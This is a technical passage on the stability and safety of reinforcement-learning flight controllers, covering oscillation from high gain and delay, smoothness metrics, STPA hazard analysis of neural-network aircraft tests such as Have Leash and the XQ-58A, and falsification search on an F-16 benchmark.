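Even with a reward that discourages large commands, a network can respond too strongly to small changes in its inputs. Its local gain at a state is the largest ratio of a change in the command to the tiny change in the state that caused it. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

holds for every pair of states s and s′, where π is the policy and the double bars denote the size of a vector. No local gain can exceed L. The value depends on how the designer scales the inputs, because a state mixes angles, speeds and other quantities.

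High local gain turns small sensor errors into large changes in the command. Suppose a gyro's readings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second. A network with a local gain of 0.5 moves the elevator half a degree for each degree per second the gyro measures, so the errors add 0.05 degrees of noise to the command, which is negligible. With a local gain of 20, the noise is 2 degrees. If the errors are independent and the network issues 100 commands a second, the changes in the elevator command then add up to an average of 226 degrees every second, even in steady flight.

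Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, trace steep policies to a second network used in training. Many algorithms train an actor, which becomes the policy, together with a critic, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of each command in each state. Training pushes the actor towards the command with the highest estimate, a*. For a single input and a single command, the slope of that best command is

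da*/ds = −Q_sa / Q_aa

where Q_aa is the curvature of the critic's estimate across commands, and Q_sa measures how fast its slope across commands changes with the state. We can picture the estimate as a hill with the best command at its top. If the hill has a sharp peak, a slight tilt hardly moves the top. If it is nearly flat, the same tilt moves the top a long way. When the size of Q_sa is at most M and the curvature is at least μ, the Lipschitz constant is at most M/μ. With M = 2, a drop in μ from 1 to 0.05 raises this ceiling from 2 to 40.

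The reward affects the curvature of the action-value function with respect to the command a. A control cost of ca² adds 2c to this curvature through the immediate reward alone. Without such a cost, the function can be almost flat wherever several commands track the target equally well.

The formula applies only where the critic meets the curvature condition, and Lee and colleagues found that ordinary critics met it in just 14 to 47% of the states visited. The formula also fails where the best command is at a limit. They argue that this is rare in practice, but the humanoid had 92.3% of its command components near the limit, so how often it happens depends on the algorithm and the task.

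The network's last stage can also make the command change steeply with its input. Designers often use tanh there to keep the output between −1 and 1. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports that aggressive learning can push this stage into saturation, where the controller responds strongly to small tracking errors and oscillates more. For example, if the output is tanh(we), where e is the error and w is a learned weight, an error of 0.05 produces 10% of the full command at w = 2 and 96% at w = 40. At w = 40, noise that flips the error from 0.05 to −0.05 moves the command almost from one limit to the other.

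A network may also react to the wrong input. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, trained networks to control the rotation rates of a small simulated quadcopter. Their best network reached a new target rate in 0.08 seconds on average, compared with 0.41 seconds for the better of two conventional controllers, but the rates showed brief spikes. The team attributed the spikes to connections that let an error on one axis affect the command for another. When they trained a network on roll alone and left the other axes to conventional controllers, the spikes disappeared. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because controlling one axis is also easier. Only 9 of about 5,000 trained controllers met the team's full specification.

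### Delay and lag that the simulator leaves out

A steep controller can perform perfectly in a simulator that responds at once and still oscillate on the aircraft. Take x as the error in pitch angle, and let the controller command a pitch rate of −kx, where k is its gain. If the aircraft carries out each command τ seconds late, the error follows

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

Without the delay, the error shrinks as e^(−kt), so a higher gain k always improves the tracking score. Training therefore tends to increase k.

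The delay puts a ceiling on k. The pitch angle trails the pitch rate by 90 degrees, and the delay adds another 360fτ degrees at frequency f. The total reaches 180 degrees at f = 1/(4τ). The gain around the loop at that frequency is k/(2πf), and it must stay below one. This gives the condition

kτ < π/2

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, k must stay below 15.7 per second, and at that limit the pitch oscillates at 2.5 Hz. The table shows three gains for a controller that can command at most 12 degrees per second in either direction.

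| Gain k, per second | Time for a small error to fall by 95%, no delay | Behaviour with a 0.1-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 s | Oscillation shrinks by 78% each cycle |
| 20 | 0.15 s | Oscillation grows, then stays at 0.9 degrees either way |
| 100 | 0.03 s | Oscillation grows, then stays at 1.1 degrees either way |

At a gain of 20, a small oscillation at first nearly doubles with each cycle. Once the error exceeds 0.6 degrees, however, the command is at its limit and cannot increase further. The larger the oscillation gets, the smaller the command becomes relative to the error, so the effective gain falls. The oscillation stops growing when the effective gain has dropped to about 15.7, and the result is a limit cycle. If kτ is at least 2, its period is 4τ and its size is

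A = U(τ − 1/(2k))

where U is the largest pitch rate the controller can command. For a bang-bang controller, k is in effect infinite and the size is Uτ, or 1.2 degrees in this example. The nose continues past the target for 0.1 seconds after each reversal of the command, because the aircraft is still carrying out the old one. A bang-bang controller with any delay in this loop will therefore keep oscillating. An average error of less than a degree may look good in a test report, although the command reverses five times a second.

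If a first-order actuator lag with time constant T replaces the pure delay, the loop stays stable at every gain k, but its damping ratio, 1/(2√(kT)), falls as the gain rises. With T = 0.1 seconds, the ratio is 0.35 at a gain of 20 and 0.16 at a gain of 100. Two lags of 0.05 seconds each, say in the actuator and a sensor filter, make the loop unstable above a gain of 40. Training in a simulator that includes only one of these two lags can therefore reward a gain that would make the real aircraft unstable.

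Flight experience is consistent with this analysis. Bøhn and colleagues tried their ideas in simulators with different parameters, flew the most promising networks and adjusted the simulation after each round. They concluded that training with a significant actuation delay and varied aircraft dynamics was crucial for the network to work on the real drone. Similarly, Kaufmann and colleagues could not fly their quadrotor with direct rotor commands, which proved too sensitive to delay.

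In a seemingly contrary result, Seyde and colleagues found that bang-bang policies, which command only the two extremes, held up about as well as ordinary ones when simulated robots received delayed, noisy or missing sensor signals. They suggest that a robot's mass smooths out the abrupt commands. But the ordinary policies were often close to bang-bang themselves, so the comparison does not show how a smooth controller would have done. The score also measured task performance, not wear or structural load.

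This smoothing can even encourage oscillation. If the elevator mainly sets the nose's angular acceleration, a 10 Hz elevator oscillation moves the pitch angle only a hundredth as much as a 1 Hz oscillation of the same size. A reward based on pitch error therefore barely penalizes the faster oscillation, even if it would shake a flexible airframe.

The smoothing is weaker when a network commands rates. Seyde and colleagues found in 2024 that bang-bang commands worked poorly when a robot arm's controller set velocities, and that acceleration control filtered them better. By analogy, abrupt pitch-rate commands may disturb an aircraft's attitude more than equally abrupt elevator commands.

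### Exploration noise and the choice of algorithm

A network can learn the value of a command only if the algorithm tries it, so training includes random variation. TD3, a common actor-critic algorithm, adds a separate random number to every command. Developers normally turn this noise off for flight, as Bøhn and colleagues did. When it is off, the noise can affect the aircraft only through what the network learned during training.

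Gavra and van Kampen (2024) investigated this in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated Cessna Citation II at Delft University of Technology. As in the earlier Citation study, their networks set the control surfaces directly, each within 10 degrees either way. The reward penalised early crashes and errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, but not control effort. They compared TD3 with a method called SERL, which keeps a population of networks, randomly alters their parameters and retains those that track best. An altered network behaves differently for a whole flight, so SERL can explore without adding noise to each command. SERL also trains a TD3 network and regularly copies it into the population.

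On a smoothness score where zero is perfectly smooth, TD3 reached −1500 ± 123 and SERL with 50 networks reached −5 ± 1. TD3 had the highest reward in that comparison, but it did worse than SERL in most of the tests with faults, although it did better when the rudder was jammed. With the ailerons limited to 1 degree, the TD3 network commanded almost 10 degrees, while SERL's best network stayed within the limit and had a 45% lower tracking error.

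A test at higher airspeed suggests that the TD3 network's gain was too high. The team trained the networks at 90 metres per second and then flew them at 150, where each degree of deflection produces 2.8 times the force. TD3's tracking error rose by 35%, while SERL's did not rise significantly. More force per degree raises the gain around the control loop, which would worsen tracking most in a controller already close to its stability limit.

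Gavra and van Kampen conclude that noisy commands come from the combination of flexible neural networks, simulated dynamics that hide rapid oscillation, and exploration noise. The comparison between SERL and TD3 fits this explanation but does not isolate the effect of exploration noise. SERL used 50 networks and trained for five million steps, while TD3 trained for one million. The two methods also used different network sizes, activation functions and learning rates, and SERL's smoothness score was an average over the population. A penalty on rapid command changes also made TD3 much smoother, so the algorithm does not inevitably produce oscillation.

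Bernini and colleagues compared four algorithms on a simulated quadcopter. With the best network from each, the largest overshoot in a test averaged 4% of the commanded change for DDPG, 6% for SAC, 12% for PPO and 20% for TD3. TD3 and its predecessor, DDPG, both usually explore with added noise, yet DDPG overshot least and TD3 most, so added noise alone cannot explain the ranking. Overshoot is also not the same as sustained oscillation.

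The Delft researchers suspect that clipping contributed to TD3's poor result. When noise pushes a command past its limit, the algorithm cuts it back to the limit. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.33, the study's setting for TD3. About 38% of the commands tried in training then land exactly on the upper limit. The training data therefore contains many extreme commands and fewer moderate ones. The researchers did not run the experiments needed to confirm this explanation.

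### How researchers measure oscillation

The most informative description of an oscillating command is its frequency spectrum. A Fourier transform splits the command into sine waves and gives the amplitude of each, so engineers can see whether any of them is close to a structural mode. Researchers often reduce the spectrum to one number. A widely used smoothness score, which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2021, is

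Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ Mᵢfᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequency components and f_s is the number of commands per second. Lower is smoother. Gavra and van Kampen take a square root, divide by the duration of the flight and put a minus sign in front, so their figures cannot be compared with scores from the original formula.

Other measures work directly on the sequence of commands. Total variation adds up the size of every change from one command to the next, which gives the total distance the command travels. Kwak and Hwang penalise a second-order difference, which for three successive commands is

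aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂

The simplest measure of oscillation is how often the command reverses direction. This count is zero for a steady ramp and large for a zigzag.

These measures can disagree. The 2025 paper *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* scores its controllers with Sm and MCI, a time-domain measure. In the inner control loop, one modified controller's Sm was 22 times lower than the original's, but its MCI was more than twice as high.

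None of them measures structural load. The table compares three steady elevator oscillations on the invented aircraft from the discussion of oscillatory failures. The aircraft's wing mode is at 5 Hz, where each degree of elevator produces 25% of limit load, compared with 5% at the other frequencies. The third column is amplitude times frequency, which is proportional to Sm for a single sine wave.

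| Command | Reversals per second | Amplitude × frequency | Total variation per second | Load, as a share of limit load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees at 5 Hz | 10 | 20 | 80 degrees | 100% |
| 2 degrees at 10 Hz | 20 | 20 | 80 degrees | 10% |
| 0.1 degrees at 20 Hz | 40 | 2 | 8 degrees | 0.5% |

The first two commands have the same smoothness score and total variation, but one produces ten times the load of the other. Counting reversals ranks all three commands in the wrong order.

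Averages over a long flight can also hide a short, dangerous sequence. In the three-reversal sequence in the FAA's design rule, a rudder that deflects 10 degrees either way travels 80 degrees in total. Over an 80-second test, that movement averages one degree per second, the same as a constant tremor of 0.05 degrees either way at 5 Hz.

Engineers could estimate the load more accurately by multiplying each part of the spectrum by the load it causes per degree at that airspeed, as Sachs and colleagues did for faulty actuators. That would distinguish the first two commands in the table. It would still not account for the timing of a command relative to the aircraft's motion, which makes rudder reversals dangerous. To include timing, engineers have to run the recorded commands through a model of the flexible aircraft, starting from the aircraft's state when the network issued them.

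## Identifying unsafe control actions by hazard analysis

The effect of a command depends on the state of the aircraft, so engineers have to work out which commands are dangerous in which situations, ideally before anyone builds the system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for doing this.

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, as *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, whereas older methods of hazard analysis look for components that might fail and trace the consequences. Control can fail while every component works, so STPA suits a learned controller, whose network may send a harmful command even though its computer and software run exactly as built. The FAA has sponsored a joint effort by civil aviation authorities to learn STPA and evaluate it for aircraft development and safety management.

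### From losses to requirements

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) explain the method with a drone that lands itself on an aircraft carrier while a remote operator supervises. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, such as the destruction of the drone. They then identify the hazards, or conditions that may lead to a loss, such as being airborne with too little fuel for another landing attempt. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. In this example, the operator supervises the drone's controller, which commands the aircraft.

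With the diagram finished, the analysts take each command and look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. Aborting a landing is normally a safe choice, but it becomes an unsafe control action if the fuel is too low. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that no control action is unsafe in itself, only in a particular context. There are four ways in which it can be unsafe:

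- The controller gives the command in a situation where it causes a hazard.
- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops the command too soon or holds it too long.

The analysts then write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the example, no component fails, but the drone has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site and estimates it from the sideslip at altitude. The estimate is too high, and the drone's rules require it to abort at once. The operator could force it to land, but has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable and so expects a normal landing. Other scenarios begin with a correct command that is not carried out correctly, for instance because the actuator is already moving at its maximum speed.

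Finally, the analysts turn the scenarios into requirements, such as a crosswind measurement from the landing site. If they add a controller or change an existing one, they have to repeat the analysis, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). This matters for learned controllers because the usual remedy for an unreliable network is another controller that corrects or replaces its commands, and the second controller can also issue unsafe commands.

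### Have Leash

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be the X-62A or a Calspan Learjet, with a safety pilot aboard. A safety filter would alter the network's commands if they threatened to cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the test area. If the aircraft exceeded other limits, its safety trips would disconnect both the network and the filter. The study produced requirements for such a test but no flight data.

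The team, most of it from the Air Force Research Laboratory and its contractors, listed five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission. It then named six hazards:

1. The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain.
2. The aircraft loses control.
3. The aircraft leaves the allowed airspace.
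4. The aircraft makes a manoeuvre so aggressive that it harms the safety pilot or exceeds the structural limits of the aircraft or a component.
5. The aircraft loses test data before anyone can copy it.
6. The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations.

An automatic system that prevents fighters from flying into the ground is required to perform a recovery manoeuvre that does not harm the pilot, the aircraft or its components. The hazard of an excessively aggressive manoeuvre comes from this requirement. It also applies to the safety filter in Have Leash, since a manoeuvre that avoids a collision could still overload the wing.

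In the control structure, the network sends its pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands to the safety filter. The filter passes them on or substitutes the closest safe ones. A selector then sends the airframe either these commands or the safety pilot's. An envelope monitor, which contains the safety trips, switches the selector to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds a limit or the pilot asks for control. The airframe's measurements go back to all of them. The analysis led the team to add signals to the diagram, including one that reports network faults to the pilot and another that shows whose commands the selector is using.

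### Soft safety constraints

Some conditions become dangerous only if they persist. A quick pass through the lead aircraft's jet wash may be harmless, but staying in it can wear out the wingman or make it lose control. Hobbs and colleagues introduced soft safety constraints for such cases. Developers train the network to respect these constraints, but the safety filter does not enforce them. The safety pilot decides whether a violation is serious enough to justify intervening.

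There are four of these constraints. Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. At the same range, it should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it. It should stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the last 60 seconds. Between 100 and 300 feet from the lead, it should fly smoothly, without abrupt high-g turns, accelerations or climbs towards the lead, and should close in at less than 10 feet per second.

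The formula for smooth flight, however, contains only the horizontal speed of one aircraft relative to the other:

√((E′_L − E′_W)² + (N′_L − N′_W)²)

Here E and N are positions to the east and north, primes again mark rates of change, and the subscripts stand for lead and wingman. Suppose the wingman's load factor swings between 0 and 2 g once a second. The people aboard would find this extremely rough, but the aircraft would move only 25 centimetres above and below its average path, and its horizontal speed would hardly change. Adding vertical speed to the formula would not solve the problem, because vertical speed would peak at 5 feet per second, half the permitted closing speed. A training penalty based on this formula would therefore do little to discourage elevator oscillation. Developers would need a separate penalty on the commands or the load factor.

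### Unsafe actions in the Have Leash analysis

The study's appendix covers the signals one by one. The table summarizes its main entries for the network, the safety filter and the safety pilot.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Gives a command that leads to a hazard or triggers a safety trip | Training that ignored safety constraints | Train with penalties for soft constraints and trip limits, or with run-time assurance active |
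| Network | Gives no command | Fault in the network component | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| Network | Gives a command too early or too late, which can make flight unstable | Network out of step with the airframe and filter | Synchronise all of them, for example with one clock |
| Safety filter | Gives a command that itself causes a hazard | Aircraft outside the filter's design range, faulty position data or mismatched units | Cover the whole range that the trips allow, and check inputs and formats |
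| Safety filter | Gives a command too late | Calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
| Safety filter | Gives no command | Lost data, or no safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| Safety pilot | Gives a harmful command | Impairment, for example from the physical stress of the manoeuvres | Check own health before flight and end the test early if in doubt |
| Safety pilot | Takes over too late or not at all | Distraction, loss of sight of the lead or a broken signal path | End the test if distracted for too long, and provide redundant signal paths |
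| Safety pilot | Takes over too early | Unfamiliarity with the filter's and trips' limits | Cover the limits in every briefing |

The entries for the network are few and general. One entry covers collisions, loss of control, airspace violations and harm to the aircraft, but does not mention oscillation. The entries for the safety filter are much more specific, probably because engineers know how a filter works and can think through each way it might fail.

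Hobbs and colleagues name duration as one of the four types of unsafe control action, but their lists for the network, the filter, the safety pilot and the envelope monitor include no command that lasts too long or too short a time. They describe the lists as work in progress. One of their requirements shows why the lists should cover duration. If the network's signal disappears, the filter should use the last command it received. If that command was 4 g, the filter may keep using it long after the manoeuvre should have ended. The filter would still prevent collisions, and the safety trips and the pilot could still intervene, but the requirement should include a time limit.

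### Have Raider, with a conventional controller

An earlier flight test, Have Raider, gave a similar task to a conventional controller. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School planned and flew it with the aircraft now called the X-62A. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) presents an STPA-based safety plan for the test and compares it with the students' standard plan.

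The standard plan listed one hazard, a mid-air collision in formation, with three causes: aircrew error, software error and loss of sight of the other aircraft. Montes started from four hazards: flying too close to another object, flying too close to terrain, losing stable flight, and leaving the test area. He found 392 unsafe control actions and wrote 46 preventive measures, 28 of which were not in the students' plan.

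Some of Montes's findings concerned how pilots interacted with the system. To set the vertical distance between the aircraft, the pilot had to type an extra digit that similar displays did not require. A pilot who forgot it would set a tenth of the intended distance. The lead pilot could also send the wingman a request by pressing a button, but had no clear confirmation that it had arrived. These problems could occur with a learned controller too. Montes also found that the formation software could not handle a turn towards the wingman, and he prohibited such turns. Engineers can find a limitation like this in the design of a conventional controller, but with a neural network they would probably discover it only by testing.

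The STPA plan took about 60 hours, compared with 10 for the standard one, and 40 of those 60 hours went to finding the unsafe actions. Montes estimated that a well-prepared team would need 40 hours in all. His comparison shows that STPA can find problems that a standard plan omits, but it does not measure how much safer the test became. Montes was developing the method he was testing, and he acknowledged that formal methods could have merged some of the 392 entries. The students' plan set a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground, which his plan lacked and which was useful because some routes passed near mountains.

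Montes mentioned structural overload as a possible hazard for other tests but did not select it for this one. This choice was defensible because the test mode restricted the aircraft to a fraction of its design limit load. But if analysts do not name structural overload as a hazard at the start, even an analysis with hundreds of entries may barely cover structural loads.

### A worked example for load factor

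Neither published analysis breaks down a network's load-factor command by all four types. The next table does this for an imaginary aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. In two of the entries, the aircraft is descending at an angle of 20 degrees and a speed of 150 metres per second, 100 metres above the lowest permitted altitude. A 4 g pull would level it out after it descends about 60 more metres, if the load factor follows the command with the 0.25-second time constant used earlier. Delaying the pull by one second would add 51 metres to the descent and take the aircraft below the limit.

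| Type | Unsafe action and context | Cause specific to a learned controller | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Commands 4 g at 1.5 times stalling speed, where the wing can produce only 2.25 g, and stalls the aircraft | Training rarely included low airspeeds | Limit the command to 90% of the load factor available at the current airspeed |
| Not given | Keeps commanding 1 g in the descent and flies below the lowest permitted altitude | The reward contained only penalties, and a flight that ended early collected fewer of them | Pull up in time to level out above the limit, and make a violation cost more in training than any continued flight |
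| Mistimed | Starts the 4 g pull one second late in the descent | Altitude readings reached the network instantly in training but arrive late on the aircraft | Keep the delay from sensor to command below 0.5 seconds, and train with at least that delay |
| Wrong duration | Holds 5 g in a long turn until the safety pilot loses consciousness | The network receives no record of how long the turn has lasted, and the simulator had no pilot | Limit the time above 4 g to what the pilot can tolerate, with a timer outside the network |

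The causes are hypotheses that engineers can check, for instance by counting how often training included low airspeeds or by comparing the total penalties for a flight that ends early and one that continues. The requirements apply to different parts of the system. Better training may reduce the number of stalls, but a limit based on airspeed has to work even if the training fails.

### When each command is acceptable but the sequence is not

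An oscillation does not fit well into any row of that table. The four types describe a command that is wrong in itself, missing, mistimed or too long, but each command in an oscillation may be moderate and brief.

Take the invented aircraft from the discussion of oscillatory failures, whose wing vibrates at 5 Hz. At that frequency, each degree of elevator oscillation eventually produces 25% of limit load. With a damping ratio of 0.02, the load after n cycles, as a share of limit load, is

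0.25A(1 − e^(−2π × 0.02n))

where A is the amplitude in degrees. This ignores the load from steady flight. At an amplitude of 6 degrees the wing reaches limit load after about 1.7 seconds, and at 12 degrees after about 0.65 seconds. A single deflection of 6 degrees might be perfectly ordinary.

The entry in the analysis therefore has to state an amplitude, a frequency, a duration and an airspeed. For this aircraft, the first three could read: "The network moves the elevator more than 2 degrees either way, at 4.5 to 5.5 Hz, for longer than half a second." In half a second, even a 12-degree oscillation would reach only about 80% of limit load. Repeated short bursts need a separate limit because about half of the vibration remains after a one-second pause.

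If the network commands load factor and a lower layer moves the elevator, engineers also need to know how that layer responds at 5 Hz, because it may greatly weaken or amplify an oscillation in the command.

Rudder reversals need a different description because their danger depends on their timing relative to the sideslip. The usual format, a command given in a dangerous context, still works if analysts include sideslip in the context.

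STPA has already found a gap in a real aircraft's protection against unsafe commands. In July 2023, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, with a remote pilot who could disconnect them. The agents commanded load factor, roll rate and throttle, and limiters kept each command between a minimum and a maximum. Bowers and Thomas's analysis before the flight found that the limiters took no account of earlier commands, so a growing oscillation could pass through them. Bowers and Thomas do not report that the agents oscillated in flight.

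The limiters also checked each command separately. They would not have stopped unsafe combinations of commands that were individually within limits, according to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. Rolling quickly while pulling hard is a plausible example, because fighters normally have a lower load-factor limit while rolling. The standard airworthiness and safety assessments were already complete, so STPA found problems that they had left open.

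The analysis also examined the transfer of control between the agent and the remote pilot. The pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and a display of "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was in control. A scripted manoeuvre meant to make the transfer safe introduced its own risks. Limiting the network's commands would not have solved these problems.

### Objections to the method

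An STPA contains only what its analysts think of. Montes did not select structural overload, and Hobbs and colleagues wrote no duration entries for the main controllers. Defenders of the method can point out that a reviewer can see when a hazard or one of the four types of unsafe control action is missing, whereas a general statement that the team considered software errors leaves little to check. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with the test team, operators and system specialists in the same room. Their own analysis took 11 days over three sessions. For oscillation, the group should include someone who knows the aircraft's structural modes.

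Software may help with the routine work. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (Martins, da Silva and colleagues) uses AI models to support STPA, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* also proposes using language models to help. Such a tool could suggest entries for every command and every type, but someone would have to supply the frequency of a wing mode.

Another objection is that STPA yields no probabilities. The standard plan for Have Raider rated a collision as improbable, while Montes gave no overall risk rating and left that problem to future work. A manager with 392 unsafe actions and limited time needs a way to rank them. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) presents one, with a case study of electric aircraft that take off vertically.

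Probabilities for a new system are often unreliable. A safety officer told Montes about a test in which a fighter was to drop two newly designed fuel tanks. The officer wanted to plan for one tank getting stuck, but the contractor had calculated that both were almost certain to drop. One stuck in flight, and the crew had no procedure for it, though the aircraft landed safely. This is a single anecdote, but the problem is at least as serious for a network, whose failure rate depends on which states it encounters. That doesn't make numbers unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues themselves want designers to set acceptable rates for how often the safety filter misses an unsafe command or corrects a safe one.

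The objection most specific to learned controllers is that STPA cannot explain what happens inside a network. In the carrier example, analysts could separate the drone's estimate of the crosswind from its rule for aborting a landing, and correct either one. A trained network usually has no such separate parts. Analysts may then have no more specific explanation than "training that does not consider safety constraints", the cause that Hobbs and colleagues give for the network's unsafe commands. *RL-STPA* acknowledges this difficulty and argues that analysts must reinterpret the method's steps for trained networks.

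Bowers and Thomas assumed that the agents "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the command limiters, automatic disconnection and test procedures were adequate under that assumption. Such an analysis remains valid after developers retrain the network, as long as the commands it can issue and the surrounding safety systems stay the same. However, it treats likely and far-fetched commands alike, so it may lead to stricter limits than a particular network needs.

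Bowers and Thomas concluded that the XQ-58A's safety systems would not prevent all likely problems, and that test procedures could make up for this only in a heavy-handed way. The design was already fixed, so the team had to work around some of the problems. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing STPA during design, when engineers can still change the limiters, the displays and the way the pilot takes over.

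## Searching for unsafe commands in simulation and flight tests

A hazard analysis produces requirements in words, such as a limit on how often a command may change direction. Engineers have to write such a requirement as a formula before they can check a controller against it in thousands of simulated flights. A computer can then score each flight by how close it came to a violation, and an algorithm can search for a starting state, a gust or a manoeuvre that makes the controller fail, a process called falsification.

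### Scoring a flight against a requirement

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. The symbol □[0,10] means "at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds", and ◇[0,2] means "at some moment from 0 to 2 seconds". A 4 g limit during a manoeuvre of 2.5 seconds is

□[0,2.5] (N < 4)

where N is the load factor. A flight either meets this requirement or breaks it, but a search algorithm needs to know by how much. STL therefore comes with a robustness score, which measures how far the flight is from a violation. At a single moment, the score for N < 4 is 4 − N. For "at every moment" the lowest score in the interval counts, and for "at some moment" the highest. When "and" joins two requirements, the lower of their scores counts. A positive result means that the flight met the requirement, and a negative one that it broke it.

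| Time, seconds | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor, g | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 − N | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

This flight scores 0.2 g. If a gust raised the peak to 4.3 g, the score would be −0.3 g. A real check would need many more samples, or it could miss a short spike.

A requirement on command reversals takes more thought. Suppose a network commands a load factor ten times a second, and the command may change direction at most three times in any second. In one second the network issues these commands, in g:

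2.0, 2.3, 2.1, 2.4, 2.1, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1

The command changes direction four times, so the score is 3 − 4 = −1. For a longer flight, the computer repeats the count for every one-second window and keeps the lowest score.

This count ignores the size of the reversals. It also changes only in whole steps, so a search algorithm often cannot use it to determine whether a slightly stronger gust brought the flight closer to a violation. A better requirement counts only reversals after which the command moves by at least 0.25 g. The movements after the four reversals are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0 g, so only three count and the flight passes. Its score is the threshold minus the fourth-largest movement, 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 g. This score falls steadily as the oscillation grows. The threshold has to come from a load calculation for the particular aircraft.

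Combining requirements with different units can mislead the search. If a flight clears the ground by 300 feet and stays within the load limit by 0.2 g, a score that takes the smaller number is 0.2. With that load margin, altitude does not affect the score until the aircraft is within 0.2 feet of the ground. Dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity reduces the problem.

Bernini and colleagues used scores of this kind to compare quadcopter controllers trained with more than 16,000 combinations of settings. They calculated the scores after training and left using them as a training reward to later work.

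### The public F-16 benchmark

Researchers need a common aircraft model to compare search methods. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) provides one, with code. Twelve of the model's variables describe the motion of an F-16, one describes the engine, and three belong to the controller. The controller's outer layer commands a load factor and roll rate, and its inner layer moves the control surfaces to follow them, much as on the X-62A. Both layers are conventional, but engineers could replace the outer one with a trained network.

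One requirement is that the load factor stay between −2 and 9 g. Loads outside this range may damage the structure, and the aircraft may need a long inspection. In a published example, a simple altitude controller that starts too far from its target altitude drives the load factor below −2 g within half a second.

The hardest task in the benchmark is avoiding the ground. In the basic case, the aircraft starts at 3,600 feet, flying at 540 feet per second with its nose 72 degrees down and its wings banked 45 degrees, about seven seconds from impact. The controller rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g until the nose is above the horizon. Other cases shift the centre of gravity or change the aerodynamic forces and moments by 40% or more.

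The model leaves out actuators, sensors and structural modes. Search built his training environment for AI agents on the same equations of motion, so if developers trained a network there and tested it on the benchmark, the test could not reveal what the training had left out.

### Random sampling and optimisation

The simplest search draws starting states and disturbances at random, simulates the flights and stops when a score is negative. If 1% of all flights fail, this takes 100 simulations on average. Random search works badly when a failure needs a particular sequence. If a violation occurs only when five successive disturbances all fall in the worst tenth of their range, the chance in any one run is 1 in 100,000. Rudder reversals like those on Flight 587 also need a particular sequence, because each reversal has to come near the end of a swing.

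Optimisation-based falsification uses the scores of earlier flights to choose the next one:

1. Simulate a few flights at random and score them.
2. Propose a new flight that is likely to score lower, for example by slightly changing the worst one so far.
3. Simulate and score it.
4. Repeat until a score is negative or the budget runs out.

A search that makes only small changes can get stuck at a flight whose neighbours all score as safer, although a real violation exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a common remedy, sometimes moves to a safer flight, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the increase in the score and T is a setting that falls during the search. For an increase of 0.05 g, the probability is 61% when T is 0.1 g and under 1% when T is 0.01 g. The search therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on one region later.

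*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the F-16 ground-collision task from a yearly competition between falsification tools. The tools could vary only the aircraft's initial bank, pitch and heading, and had to find a start from which it hit the ground within 15 seconds. Each had ten trials. In four sets of results, every trial found a crash, after averages of 46, 123, 147 and 389 simulations. One tool, ATheNA, lets engineers add a hint to the score. For the F-16, the hint was to start with more bank and a lower nose. The organisers' checking software does not yet support the F-16 model, so nobody has independently confirmed these crashes.

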